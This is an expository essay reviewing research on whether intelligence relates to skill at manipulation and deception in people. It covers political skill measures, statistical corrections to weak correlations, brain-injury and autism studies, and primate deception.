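*Construct Validation of Political Skill* (Thenhaus, 2011), a smaller study for a doctoral dissertation, also casts doubt on the inventory. It tested undergraduates with substantial work experience and found that their inventory scores were not significantly related to their behavior or their sensitivity to other people. The scores overlapped so much with those from questionnaires on emotional intelligence, self-monitoring and social skill that all four seemed to measure how good people are with others in general, or how good they believe they are.

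If self-ratings are this inaccurate, a study that uses them could miss a substantial relationship between intelligence and political skill. Suppose intelligence correlated .40 with people's real political skill, but the inventory correlated only .17 with that skill. Unless intelligence affected the self-ratings in some other way, we would expect it to correlate only about .07 with the inventory, and a study would need about 1,600 people to have a good chance of detecting that. The .17 is a pessimistic assumption, since Weng and Zhao's rewards gave people a reason to exaggerate, but the example shows that the null result is weak evidence about the skill itself.

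### When colleagues do the rating

Asking colleagues avoids some of these problems. *Political skill construct and criterion‐related validation* (Ferris, Blickle and colleagues, 2008) combined self-ratings with other people's ratings of 467 employees and found the same four parts of political skill. Coworkers evidently divide political skill into much the same parts as the people they rate, but they could still be wrong about who has it.

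When one person rates both an employee's political skill and her performance, a correlation between the two may only show that the rater likes her. Blickle, Ferris and colleagues (2011) addressed this in the three studies of *A multi-source, multi-study investigation of job performance prediction by political skill* by having one assessor rate political skill and another rate performance. They point out that earlier research on political skill and job performance had relied entirely on self-reports.

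Two raters could still share a false impression of a colleague. Raters give high marks for sincerity to both successful manipulators and sincere colleagues because they can't tell them apart.

Measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion are more convincing. In one study that Blickle and colleagues describe in their review, car salespeople who were both extraverted and politically skilled sold the most cars. *A Predictive Investigation of Reputation as Mediator of the Political-Skill/Career-Success Relationship* (Blickle, Schneider and colleagues, 2011) reports that political skill predicted the income and position of 135 employees a year later. Politically skilled people seem to reach higher positions partly because they acquire better reputations. But success can also raise people's opinion of their own skill, and a year isn't long enough to be sure which came first.

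These results suggest that the inventory measures something useful, perhaps including confidence. They don't help much with the question about intelligence, because answering it requires giving the same people an intelligence test and a good test of political skill.

### The dispute over practical intelligence

The psychologist Robert Sternberg has long argued that people handle everyday problems with a practical intelligence that is largely separate from the academic kind that IQ tests measure. In work from 1985 that Ferris and colleagues cite, he described a social side of intelligence that he considered independent of verbal and problem-solving ability. If he is right, a high IQ should help little in office politics.

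Sternberg and Richard Wagner tested the broader idea with questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up at work without being taught. Test-takers read about a problem, such as how to make a good impression in a new job, and rated several possible responses. Sternberg and Wagner compared these ratings with those of successful people in the field, and reported that tacit knowledge predicted success and was only weakly related to IQ.

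Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist who studies general intelligence, published a long critique of this evidence in 2003. She argued that it came from a few studies, often with few participants from highly selected groups, and that Sternberg and his colleagues had greatly overstated what it showed. Nearly all students at an elite university have high IQs, so we should expect a weak correlation between IQ and know-how among them even if the two are related in the general population.

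Research on situational judgment tests, which are much like Sternberg and Wagner's tests, gives Gottfredson some support. Gill and colleagues cite a correlation of .32 between these tests and cognitive ability, so we would expect someone with an IQ of 130 to score higher than about 74 people in 100. Practical judgment is therefore related to intelligence, though far from identical to it.

Weng and Zhao's test of political skill is also a situational judgment test. They didn't measure intelligence, but it would be surprising if their test didn't correlate with it.

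### Intelligence and leadership

Another approach is to look at who ends up in charge instead of testing political skill. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of .21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to .27 after they corrected for many studies having a narrower range of intelligence than the general population. With a correlation of .27, we would expect someone with an IQ of 130 to rank above about 71 in 100 people in leadership, but about 29 in 100 people with that IQ would be below average in leadership.

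The correlation was stronger when researchers measured a leader's intelligence by other people's impressions instead of a written test. People may assume that whoever is in charge is clever, or choose leaders who seem clever. Either would reward a talent for appearing intelligent, which could well be a form of political skill. But intelligence predicted objective measures of leadership about as well as it predicted people's opinions, so impressions can't be the whole explanation.

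The relationship also depended on how much stress leaders were under and how directive they were. Judge and colleagues interpret this as support for cognitive resource theory, which holds that a leader's intelligence helps most when she is calm enough to think and tells her group what to do. Such a leader can succeed by making good plans and giving clear instructions, without being subtle.

A very high IQ may even be a disadvantage. In 2017, John Antonakis and two colleagues reported a study of 379 middle managers who had taken the Wonderlic and whose colleagues had rated their leadership. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. One possible reason is that very intelligent leaders use ideas and language that their colleagues find hard to follow, much as the "curse of knowledge" may hurt intelligent players in the beauty contest. But few managers have extremely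 high IQs, so the decline is less certain than the rise. The ratings also reflect how leaders came across to colleagues, and someone who comes across badly may still be good at getting their way.

### Politicians and chief executives

Swedish records let researchers study who reaches powerful positions across a whole country. For decades, the military gave nearly all Swedish men an intelligence test at about 18, when it assessed them for compulsory service. Because the men took the test before their careers began, career success can't have affected their scores.

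Ernesto Dal Bó and his colleagues used these records in 2017 to study Swedish politicians, from local councils to the national parliament. On average, the politicians had scored higher than the population they represented. They had also scored higher than people from the same families, so a privileged upbringing doesn't fully explain the difference.

Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer did a similar study of chief executives in 2018, with data on more than a million men. Those who ran large companies were more intelligent than average, but not exceptionally so. For each of them, there were more than a hundred male managers who had a better combination of traits than the typical large-company chief executive but did not get such a job during the study period.

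These studies are much larger than any laboratory experiment on lying, and they measure real outcomes. They are still indirect evidence about manipulation, because people can reach a high position for many other reasons. For example, two sisters might be equally intelligent. Clara wants to run a company, studies engineering, and gets her first job through her godfather. Twenty years later she is a chief executive and has rarely needed to outmaneuver anyone. Helen is a far better manipulator, but she finds management dull and teaches music, so a study of chief executives would count Clara as the success.

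Intelligence also helps people get into universities and qualify for professions, long before office politics matters, and many organizations choose their managers from among graduates and professionals. This selection could make leaders more intelligent than average even if intelligence did nothing for political skill. Selection could also hide a benefit of intelligence, because if a company promotes only people who are already good at their work, the candidates may differ too little in intelligence for it to affect who gets promoted.

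Becoming a politician requires persuading people, including the party members who choose the candidates, but a candidate may win their support because she understands the budget or has delivered leaflets for ten years. The results for politicians and executives make it unlikely that intelligence is a serious handicap in reaching the top. They can't show how much of its benefit, if any, comes from skill at manipulation.

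### Scientists and office politics

Strong scientists sometimes lose laboratory space to weaker ones, and research on other workers suggests how this could happen. Treadway and others found that good past performance gave employees more influence over their colleagues only if the employees were politically skilled. In three of four studies that Blickle and colleagues describe, the employees with the worst performance ratings were highly conscientious but lacked social skill. Supervisors may have seen them as demanding and inflexible. A scientist with excellent results and high standards could fail in the same way.

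None of this shows that scientists are especially likely to lack political skill. In Sternberg and Wagner's research, academic psychologists answered questions about problems in an academic career. Those with better practical judgment tended to have more citations, so in this group, knowing how to manage a career went with scientific success. But the questions covered more than influencing people, and citations depend partly on being well known.

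Stories about brilliant but helpless researchers can't show how common such researchers are, because nobody tells stories about the brilliant scientist who gets on well with the dean and keeps her laboratory. If she is very skilled politically, her colleagues may not think of her as political. Hiring can also create a misleading pattern within a department. If a university hires some people for outstanding research and others mainly because they interview well, its best researchers could be less charming than their colleagues, even if research ability and charm were unrelated among all the applicants.

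To find out whether scientists are worse at office politics, researchers would have to compare them with people of similar intelligence in other jobs, such as lawyers and managers. Self-ratings would be a poor measure of political skill. A live negotiation would be better, especially if the participants had to win over someone who didn't already respect their work.

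## What can a weak correlation show about two abilities?

Most of the correlations that researchers have found between intelligence and skill at dealing with people are between .10 and .30. Two closely related abilities can produce a correlation of .17 if researchers measure them badly or study people who are too much alike, so these weak correlations don't necessarily mean that the two abilities have little to do with each other. Even a perfectly accurate correlation leaves some questions open, such as what happens to one ability when the other increases greatly.

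### Noisy measurements

When each person tells only one lie, an easy or difficult topic can greatly change their score. *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) points out that such errors are random for each person but predictably pull the correlation toward zero.

The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. It runs from 0 to 1. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a way to estimate what the correlation would be without the luck:

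corrected *r* = observed *r* ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Raven's scores correlate at about .17 with the believability of spoken lies. Suppose the Raven's test has a reliability of .8 and a single lie, judged by three people, has a reliability of .4. Correcting for this unreliability means dividing .17 by the square root of .8 × .4, which is about .57. The correlation between intelligence and lying skill would then be .30, nearly twice the observed figure.

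The .4 is a guess, and the corrected correlation depends heavily on it. If the reliability for the lie were .2, the corrected correlation would be about .43, and if it were .7, about .23. Dividing also magnifies the uncertainty that comes from testing only 318 people. Even if .8 and .4 were exactly right, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .5. PSYCTC, a website with a calculator for this correction, recommends caution because the result can be greater than 1, which is impossible for a correlation. For example, an observed correlation of .50 with reliabilities of .4 and .5 is corrected to 1.12.

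A better solution is to measure people more than once. Spearman (1910) also described in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* how reliability increases with the number of measurements. If one lie has a reliability of .4, the average of four similar lies has a reliability of about .73. In the illustration, researchers who collected four lies from each person could expect to observe a correlation of about .23 without any correction. Schumacker writes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction is not a substitute for precise measurement.

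Measurement noise is a much less convincing explanation for the near-zero correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism. In *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, Michels included only studies in which both measures had a reliability of at least .60. Correcting for noise could therefore raise the average correlation from .024 to .04 at most, and even .069, the top of the plausible range, to only about .12.

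The correction also does nothing about a test that consistently measures the wrong thing, as self-ratings of political skill may do.

### Groups that are too much alike

Studying people who are too much alike, such as students at an elite university, also weakens a correlation. Psychologists call this range restriction, and the usual correction for it goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903. Revelle, in *rangeCorrection*, the manual page for a statistics program, gives it as:

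*R* = *r*(*S*/*s*) ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²(*S*²/*s*²))

Here *r* is the correlation in the sample, and *R* is the estimated correlation in the full population. The standard deviation of intelligence is *s* in the sample and *S* in the full population. Suppose a study finds that *r* is .17, and *S* is 1.5 times *s*. Then *R* is about .25.

A ratio of 1.5 is realistic. The IQs of Michels's 50 liars had a standard deviation of 10 instead of the usual 15, and correcting for this would raise the correlation in that experiment from .145 to about .21. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* reports that in hiring research, the standard deviation of cognitive test scores in the restricted group is typically about .70 of the full group's, which gives a ratio of about 1.4.

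Some groups are much narrower. Kell et al. (2013) describe how Bill Gates chose scientists for a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing by giving candidates increasingly difficult tests of IQ, mathematics and computer science until 20 of the 2,000 remained. If a laboratory hired the top 1 percent of applicants on a single intelligence test, and intelligence correlated .30 with lying skill among the applicants, the correlation among the people hired would be only about .10, and a scientist working there would see almost no connection between the two.

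Researchers can correct for both problems, but Hunter and colleagues show that the order matters. When people were selected on the test itself, researchers need to correct for range first and then for noise. If the reliabilities of .8 and .4 hold in the full population, the illustrative .17 becomes .25 and then .44. These methods could mislead, since three assumed numbers are enough to more than double the correlation.

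These corrections may well have misled researchers who study hiring. Sackett (2023) describes an influential estimate that used both kinds of correction, which raised the correlation between intelligence and job performance from .28 to .51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that psychologists, themselves included, had often overcorrected for range restriction. They lower the average estimates for many hiring methods by .10 to .20.

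They mainly object that psychologists applied the same correction to everyone. If an employer keeps the top half of applicants on an intelligence test, the standard deviation of their scores falls to .60 of what it was. But hiring by interview hardly narrows the range of intelligence. The standard deviation stays at .90 or more of what it was, provided that interview ratings correlate with intelligence at .50 or less and the employer hires more than one applicant in ten.

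Choosing the right population is also difficult. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* argues that for a hiring test it should be everyone who applied for the job, a group that often nobody has tested. For a question about human abilities in general, it would be closer to all adults. A dean who wants to know which of her current scientists will negotiate well can use the weak correlation among those scientists, because she has to choose from them. She would be wrong to conclude from it that intelligence doesn't help people negotiate. The psychologist Cyril Burt, quoted in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, described a similar mistake, calling it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed it.

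### How selection can reverse a relationship

A correlation can even change sign when an institution selects people for both abilities, as a university may do with research and charm. If the university adds each applicant's two scores and accepts the top half, a poor researcher can get in only by being very charming, so the weaker researchers it accepts will tend to be the more charming ones.

Sackett, Lievens and colleagues simulated this kind of selection in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (2007). Two abilities that were unrelated among applicants had a correlation of -.47 among those accepted. When the correlation among applicants was .50, it fell to .05 among those accepted. It fell only to .35 when applicants had to pass one test and then the other, because a high score on one could no longer make up for a low score on the other.

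They also found a real example among 1,787 medical and dental students in Belgium, who had passed an entrance exam that combined tests of cognitive ability and science knowledge with two other tests. Among these students, cognitive ability and science knowledge correlated at just .13, surprisingly low for two such similar tests. When the researchers corrected for how the exam had selected students, the correlation rose to .46. They knew exactly which scores had decided admission, so this correction was far more trustworthy than one based on a guess.

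The same problem has led to a recent dispute about child prodigies. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on top performers in fields such as science, music, sports and chess. According to Fortune (2026), the analysis covered 34,000 high achievers and found that, among the best adults, those with higher peak performance had tended to perform worse early in life. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), replied that selection would produce a negative correlation among elite performers even if early and adult performance were positively related in the whole population. If he is right, the result gives parents no reason to worry about a talented child, but it doesn't prove that early success helps either.

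Everyday experience has this bias too. *Are smart people's personal experiences biased against general intelligence?* argues that people choose whom to spend time with based on several traits, including intelligence, which tends to make those traits negatively correlated among the people they know. A professor might have lunch with a tactless colleague who is brilliant or an unintelligent one who is good company, but she has no reason to have lunch with one who is both tactless and unintelligent. She could easily come to believe that brilliance makes people tactless.

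### Individuals at the extremes

A correlation also allows for many exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence and manipulation skill correlate at .20 and that both follow a bell curve. Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence, with an IQ of 145, has an expected manipulation skill of .20 × 3, or 0.6 standard deviations above average. People with that IQ vary around 0.6 nearly as much as everyone else varies around zero:

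| Manipulation skill | Everyone | People with an IQ of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 50% | 27% |
| More than 1 standard deviation above average | 16% | 34% |
| More than 2 standard deviations above average | 2% | 8% |

More than a quarter of these extremely intelligent people would be worse than average at manipulating others. But someone in this group would be about twice as likely as other people to be good at it, and more than three times as likely to be very good.

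The same is true in the other direction. People three standard deviations above average in manipulation skill would have an average IQ of 109, and about 27 percent of them would have an IQ below 100. Most of them would be fairly ordinary intellectually.

People who are outstanding in both intelligence and manipulation would be very rare. In a population of a million, about 1,350 people would be at least three standard deviations above average in intelligence, but only about 11 of them would reach the same level in manipulation. If the abilities were unrelated, there would be only about two such people, so their rarity doesn't mean that the abilities conflict. Combinations of extreme traits are rare unless the traits are closely related. In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac used simulated data to estimate that fewer than 85 people in a million are exceptional in intelligence, conscientiousness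 and emotional stability all at once.

These calculations depend on the relationship being a straight line all the way to the extremes, which is hard to check. Only about one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or higher, so an experiment with 400 ordinary adults probably wouldn't include one. The leadership ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, which suggests that some relationships are curved.

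### Rank and level

Because a correlation only compares people within a group, it can change when the group changes, even if the abilities themselves work in exactly the same way. A simple model shows how large the change can be. Suppose children's skill at arithmetic and their skill at lying both depend on a shared level, which might be their general mental development:

arithmetic = shared level + one random amount

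lying = shared level + another random amount

The random amounts are unrelated to each other and each has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two skills is then *v* ÷ (*v* + 1), where *v* is the square of the shared level's standard deviation.

Children in a class of nine-year-olds are at a similar stage of development, so the shared level might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, which gives a correlation of .25 ÷ 1.25, or .20. Across a whole school, with pupils from 5 to 18, the standard deviation might be 3, which gives a correlation of 9 ÷ 10, or .90. These numbers are only an illustration, but a researcher could report that arithmetic and lying are almost separate after studying the class, or almost the same thing after studying the school.

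The gap between a child's two skills comes entirely from the random amounts, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 in both the class and the school. Gaps of that size determine the rankings within the class, but they are small compared with the difference between a five-year-old and an eighteen-year-old in the school.

Suppose Nina is 14 and her classmates average 12 on both skills. She scores 13 in arithmetic but only 10 in lying, so she is probably one of the two or three worst liars in her class. The nine-year-olds average 6 and almost none of them would reach 10, so she would still be the best liar in a room full of them.

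The same arithmetic applies when two supervisors rate the same employees. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses the formula *R* = 1 − *u*²(1 − *r*) to estimate how well raters would agree about a more varied group. Here *r* is the correlation in the original group, *R* is the estimated correlation in the more varied group, and *u* is the original group's standard deviation divided by the more varied group's. In the school example, *u*² is 1.25 ÷ 10, so an *r* of .20 again gives an *R* of .90.

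This all assumes that the shared level contributes equally to both skills, in every group and at every level. Suppose instead that raising the shared level by one unit improves arithmetic by one unit but lying by only 0.2. The correlation still rises in the wider group, from about .04 to .49. But a child whose shared level is five units higher should on average be five units better at arithmetic and only one unit better at lying. Two skills can therefore be moderately correlated even when one improves much more than the other as the shared level rises.

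The assumption could fail in other ways. Lying might stop improving once a child is good enough to fool most people. Or talent might explain the differences within a class, while schooling, which could affect lying much less, explains those between classes. We can't tell from a correlation in a narrow group whether any of this is true. Researchers would have to measure both skills across the wide range, as would anyone who wants to apply the model to AI systems.

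### Abilities that are necessary but not sufficient

A person must be able to hold a pen to forge a signature, but few people who hold a pen well are good forgers. Intelligence could similarly be necessary for manipulation without being sufficient for it, and a correlation would be a poor way to find out.

Suppose a swindle is impossible for anyone with an IQ below 100. Above that, one person in five can pull it off, and additional intelligence makes no difference. The correlation between IQ and success would be only about .27, even though an IQ of at least 100 is necessary. If the minimum were 70 instead, the correlation would be about .03, because 98 percent of people would meet the requirement. In both cases, the correlation among people above the minimum would be zero.

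According to *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, psychologist Randall Salekin and others suggested in 2004 that people with dark personalities might need a certain level of intelligence to exploit others effectively. This could be true even if intelligence and manipulation skill were almost uncorrelated.

To test whether manipulation requires a minimum level of intelligence, researchers would need to check whether skilled manipulators are absent below that level, rather than look for an average trend. There could still be many unskilled manipulators above it. Michels's sample of 50 liars is unsuitable for this test because most were students, and few students have low IQs. Measurement error is also a problem, since one person with a low IQ who tells a lucky lie could seem to prove that intelligence isn't necessary.

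It is just as hard to show that extra intelligence stops helping above some point. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) call this "threshold effect" an illusion, at least for outstanding intellectual achievement. They argue that the effects of differences within the top 1 percent of ability are clear when researchers use measures with enough room at the top and wait long enough for people to develop expertise. When a task is too easy, the best performers score about the same as people who are merely good. Fooling a stranger for half a minute, as in Wright and colleagues' lying game, may be such a task.

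### Three meanings of "dissociation"

When people say that intelligence and manipulation "dissociate", they may mean that the correlation between them is low, that some people have one ability without the other, or that the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Each of these claims can be true when another is false.

A low correlation doesn't show that two abilities have separate mechanisms. In the class of nine-year-olds, arithmetic and lying correlate at only .20, even though the same mental development drives both. A high correlation doesn't show that the mechanisms are shared, either. People who run every day tend to have both strong hearts and strong legs, but someone who breaks a leg still has a strong heart.

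Exceptions are good evidence against claims that one ability guarantees or requires another. A brilliant researcher who can't deceive anyone shows that research ability isn't enough for deception. Only an unintelligent person who deceives people brilliantly would show that great skill at deception doesn't require intelligence. It also matters whether the researcher can't deceive anyone or, like Nina, is only worse at it than the people around her. A few exceptions are weak evidence about the size of the correlation, because even if intelligence and manipulation skill correlated at .50, about 12 percent of people with an IQ of 130 would be below average at manipulation.

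If the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms, it should be possible to damage or improve one without affecting the other. Studies that test healthy people once can't establish this, however many people take part. Researchers need cases in which something such as an injury or a course of training has changed one ability, to see whether the other changed too.

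## What do brain injury, autism and the comparison of species add?

Some brain injuries barely change a person's IQ but ruin their marriage, career and judgment of other people. Such cases can reveal separate mechanisms for intelligence and social ability, though the injuries rarely damage social ability alone.

### A man who passed the tests

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, whose case Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. EVR had been prudent and responsible at home and at work until surgeons removed a brain tumor when he was 35. The operation left damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. He became so unreliable and disorganized that he fell out of work, then started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His marriage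 ended, a relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly all the usual tests of language, intelligence and attention.

EVR seems to have known what a sensible person would do without being able to do it himself. Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, mention that he did well on tests of social knowledge, including a test of predicting what would happen next in a cartoon and an interview about moral problems.

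EVR lost his money and his marriage through his behavior, so he wasn't a successful manipulator, although Eslinger and Damasio's name for his condition, "acquired sociopathy", suggests manipulation. His problems also weren't purely social. In an experiment described by Schneider and Koenigs, patients with similar damage had to suggest ways of handling an angry friend at a party, or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. They thought of fewer workable solutions than other people did.

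Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, suggests that these patients have trouble comparing what different options are worth to them. This could explain a bad investment, a bad marriage, and why patients with this damage made more money than healthy people in some gambling experiments, where fear of risk leads healthy people to turn down good bets. If Fellows is right, EVR shows that a high IQ doesn't guarantee good decisions, but his case is much weaker evidence about whether manipulation has its own mechanism.

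Such patients' intelligence may also be less well preserved than it appears. In 1995 John Duncan and two colleagues described people with frontal damage who still had high Wechsler scores but did much worse on tests of fluid intelligence. Wechsler scores depend heavily on knowledge acquired before the injury, so they can stay high even when reasoning ability has declined.

### What lost reasoning explains

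In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010) investigated how many of the problems that follow frontal damage are due to lower fluid intelligence. They gave 44 patients and a group of healthy people a timed test of puzzles with geometrical figures. The patients averaged an IQ of 91 on this test and the healthy group averaged 104, although the two groups' estimated IQs before the injuries were about the same.

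The patients also did worse on a card-sorting test, in which people discover a rule by trial and error and then have to notice that it has changed. They averaged about 13 errors, compared with 8 for the healthy group. But patients did about as well as healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. The same was true of a word-listing test and, in a second experiment, of a gambling game that researchers often use to study patients like EVR.

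Lower fluid intelligence could, however, explain only part of the patients' difficulty in noticing social blunders. In the second experiment, 20 patients and 25 healthy people read 20 short stories and had to say whether anyone in them had said something inappropriate. In half of the stories, a character said something hurtful without meaning to. The patients made about 2.5 mistakes on average and the healthy people about 0.9.

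This is evidence that understanding a social situation takes more than reasoning ability, but the other abilities it requires may not be specifically social. Fluid intelligence also did not explain the patients' difficulties with interpreting proverbs, suppressing an obvious response and dividing 15 minutes among five office tasks. People who did worse than their fluid intelligence predicted on one of these tests tended to do worse than predicted on the others, including the one about blunders. Roca and colleagues found that these difficulties were greatest in patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe. When they later studied Parkinson's disease and a form of dementia, they again found that lower fluid intelligence explained some problems but not others. According to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, which summarizes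 this work, fluid intelligence most consistently failed to explain problems on multitasking tests.

Few studies of brain damage have tested deception directly. In 2001, Donald Stuss and two colleagues had an assistant mislead patients about where an object was hidden. Patients with damage near the middle of the frontal lobes, especially on the right, had trouble detecting the deception. Nobuhito Abe and his colleagues reported in 2009 that people with Parkinson's disease found it harder than healthy people to give false answers, and that this difficulty was related to lower activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex. Both studies suggest that deception depends on the frontal lobes. Fluid intelligence depends on them too, so the studies don't show that the two abilities are separate.

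### Looking for the reverse pattern

A patient may keep his reasoning but lose his social judgment because social judgment is the harder skill. In the same way, a runner with a mild knee injury may still be able to walk, which doesn't show that walking and running use different legs. To rule out difficulty as the explanation, neuropsychologists look for patients with the opposite pattern, who reason badly but handle people well.

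Blair and Cipolotti compared two patients who came close to forming such a pair. J.S., an electrical engineer in his fifties, became violent after a head injury. He hit nurses and blamed them for being too slow, and once kept pushing a woman around in her wheelchair while she screamed. He had trouble recognizing angry and disgusted faces and working out when characters in a story would feel afraid, angry or embarrassed. Blair and Cipolotti suggest that people normally avoid behaving this way because they expect it to make others angry, and that J.S. could no longer anticipate that anger. Manipulating people also requires anticipating their anger, so the injury probably made J.S. worse at it, even as it made him more callous.

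The other patient, C.L.A., failed all seven tests of mental control that Blair and Cipolotti report, including two that J.S. passed, but had no unusual problems with social behavior. Mental control and social behavior can therefore break down separately. The two cases don't show that intelligence and social behavior can do so, because the patients had similar scores on intelligence tests. J.S. and C.L.A. had verbal IQs of 98 and 96, and both solved 8 of 12 Raven's puzzles. And C.L.A. only had to behave acceptably, which is much easier than deceiving someone.

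A child known as GC is closer to the reverse pattern. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes GC as an eight-year-old with almost no intact frontal lobe on either side. GC had poor mental control and difficulty with abstract thought, but social and emotional abilities were considerably better preserved. However, a child's brain may reorganize after damage in ways that an adult's can't, and an eight-year-old doesn't face adult social demands such as managing a business partner.

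Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, suggests that being sociable doesn't make someone good at manipulation. Most people with the syndrome have an intellectual disability, but they are often talkative and unusually interested in other people. Many also have difficulty with theory-of-mind tests, and their trust in strangers makes them easy to exploit.

Single cases can also mislead because similar injuries have different effects. Phineas Gage, a railroad foreman, reportedly became unreliable and rude after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with a very similar injury whose intelligence and social life remained largely normal over eight years of testing. Someone who studied only E.L. might conclude that the damaged part of the brain hardly matters for social behavior.

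Studies of brain injury give good evidence that social judgment depends on more than what IQ tests measure. They give little evidence that manipulation can survive without reasoning, because none of them includes a patient with severely impaired reasoning who can still carry out an elaborate deception.

### Autism and the use of explicit reasoning

Autistic people often find some kinds of social communication difficult, but they vary widely, and many have average or high IQs. Research on them is useful here because some seem to use reasoning to solve social problems that other people handle intuitively.

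In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a doll named Sally, who put a marble in her basket and left. Another doll moved the marble to a box, and the researchers then asked the children where Sally would look for it. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children pointed to the box, where the marble was, instead of the basket, where Sally would think it was. Twelve of 14 children with Down syndrome answered correctly despite having lower mental ages on average, so low general ability can't explain the autistic children's mistakes.

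Autistic children with better language skills were more likely to pass tests like this. Francesca Happé estimated in 1995 that an autistic child needed the verbal ability of a typical nine-year-old to have an even chance of passing, while other children needed only that of a four-year-old. One explanation is that the autistic children were working out the answer through language. But Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued in 2019 that many of these tests require too much language to show that autistic people lack a theory of mind. They also pointed out that different theory-of-mind tests often give inconsistent results.

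Beate Sodian and Uta Frith tested deception more directly in 1992. Children had to keep a thief from taking candy from a box, either by locking the box or by telling him it was locked. Many autistic children readily locked the box but had trouble telling the lie. They wanted to stop the thief and understood how a lock would help, so their difficulty seems to have been in changing what he believed.

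Autistic people can still lie. Annie Li and her colleagues found in 2011 that autistic children lied both to hide something they had done wrong and to be polite. They were more likely than other children to contradict their lies later. Unlike other children's, their lying was unrelated to how well they understood false beliefs, which suggests that they may have been lying in a different way.

Bob van Tiel and his colleagues reported in 2021 that autistic adults playing a computer game deceived their opponents as often as other adults did, and more often when the deception was complicated. The autistic players deceived less at first but learned faster, and they took longer to detect deception. The researchers suggest that they were reasoning consciously about what the other player thought. A computer game gives people time to do this, so the result may not apply to conversation, where a five-second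 pause can look suspicious.

Research on autism also suggests that reasoning can partly replace intuition. In 2019 Lucy Livingston and her colleagues studied 136 autistic teenagers and looked for those with good social skills despite poor scores on a theory-of-mind test. These teenagers tended to have higher IQs and better mental control than those who had both poor scores and poor social skills. They also reported more anxiety, perhaps because compensating is tiring.

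Atsushi Senju and his colleagues had found something similar in 2009 by tracking eye movements. Autistic adults could say where a person with a false belief would look for an object, but unlike other adults, they didn't look there in advance. Later researchers have struggled to get even non-autistic people to look ahead reliably in such experiments, so this result is less convincing than it first seemed.

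If explicit reasoning can substitute for intuition, a brilliant person with poor social instincts could still be good at planned deception, such as writing a misleading report, but would probably do worse when she has to improvise. Intelligence might therefore matter more for people with weaker intuition, which would be hard to see in a correlation across everyone. This doesn't make autism a good explanation for tactless scientists in general, since people can be tactless for many other reasons and plenty of autistic people are considerate and well liked.

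### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

Evolution gives a reason to expect intelligence and manipulation to be closely connected. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that monkeys and apes are cleverer than they need to be to find food, and that they need their intelligence to deal with one another. An ape that lives in a group has to keep track of friends and rivals who are making plans of their own, a problem Humphrey compared to chess. Cleverer animals would leave more offspring, so the next generation would face cleverer rivals and the process would continue.

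Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* popularized the hypothesis that competition and alliances within groups drove the growth of primate intelligence. The hypothesis concerns the abilities of whole species. It doesn't predict that people who score high on the Mach-IV will be cleverer than others, because honest people inherited the same large brains. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* points out that the term "Machiavellian intelligence" comes from evolutionary psychology, though Bereczkei has used it to argue that people with Machiavellian personalities have special mental abilities.

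Byrne and Whiten asked experts on primates for examples of tactical deception, in which an animal uses normal behavior in a way that misleads another to its own advantage. In one of their best-known examples, a young baboon watched an adult female dig up food, then screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased her away, and he ate the food.

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, used these records to compare species. The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which is especially large in apes and humans. According to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*, the comparison covered 18 species from all the main branches of primates. Members of species with a larger neocortex deceived one another more often, even after Byrne and Corp allowed for how much researchers had studied each species. The size of the rest of the brain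 and the size of the group made no significant difference.

A statement from the University of St Andrews, *Monkeying around* (2004), presented this as proof that larger brains directly improve social skill. But the study measured how often animals deceived, not how well. The records also include only the deceptions that humans noticed, and a scientist who expects chimpanzees to be cunning may report more deceptions. We also don't know what the animals understood. The baboon may have learned that screaming near an adult with food gets him a meal, without any idea of what his mother believed.

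### Fruit, cooperation and the cost of a brain

Finding food may have required more intelligence than Humphrey thought. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes an older hypothesis that primate brains grew because many species eat fruit. Leaves are nearly everywhere, but a fruit eater has to remember where the trees are and when their fruit ripens.

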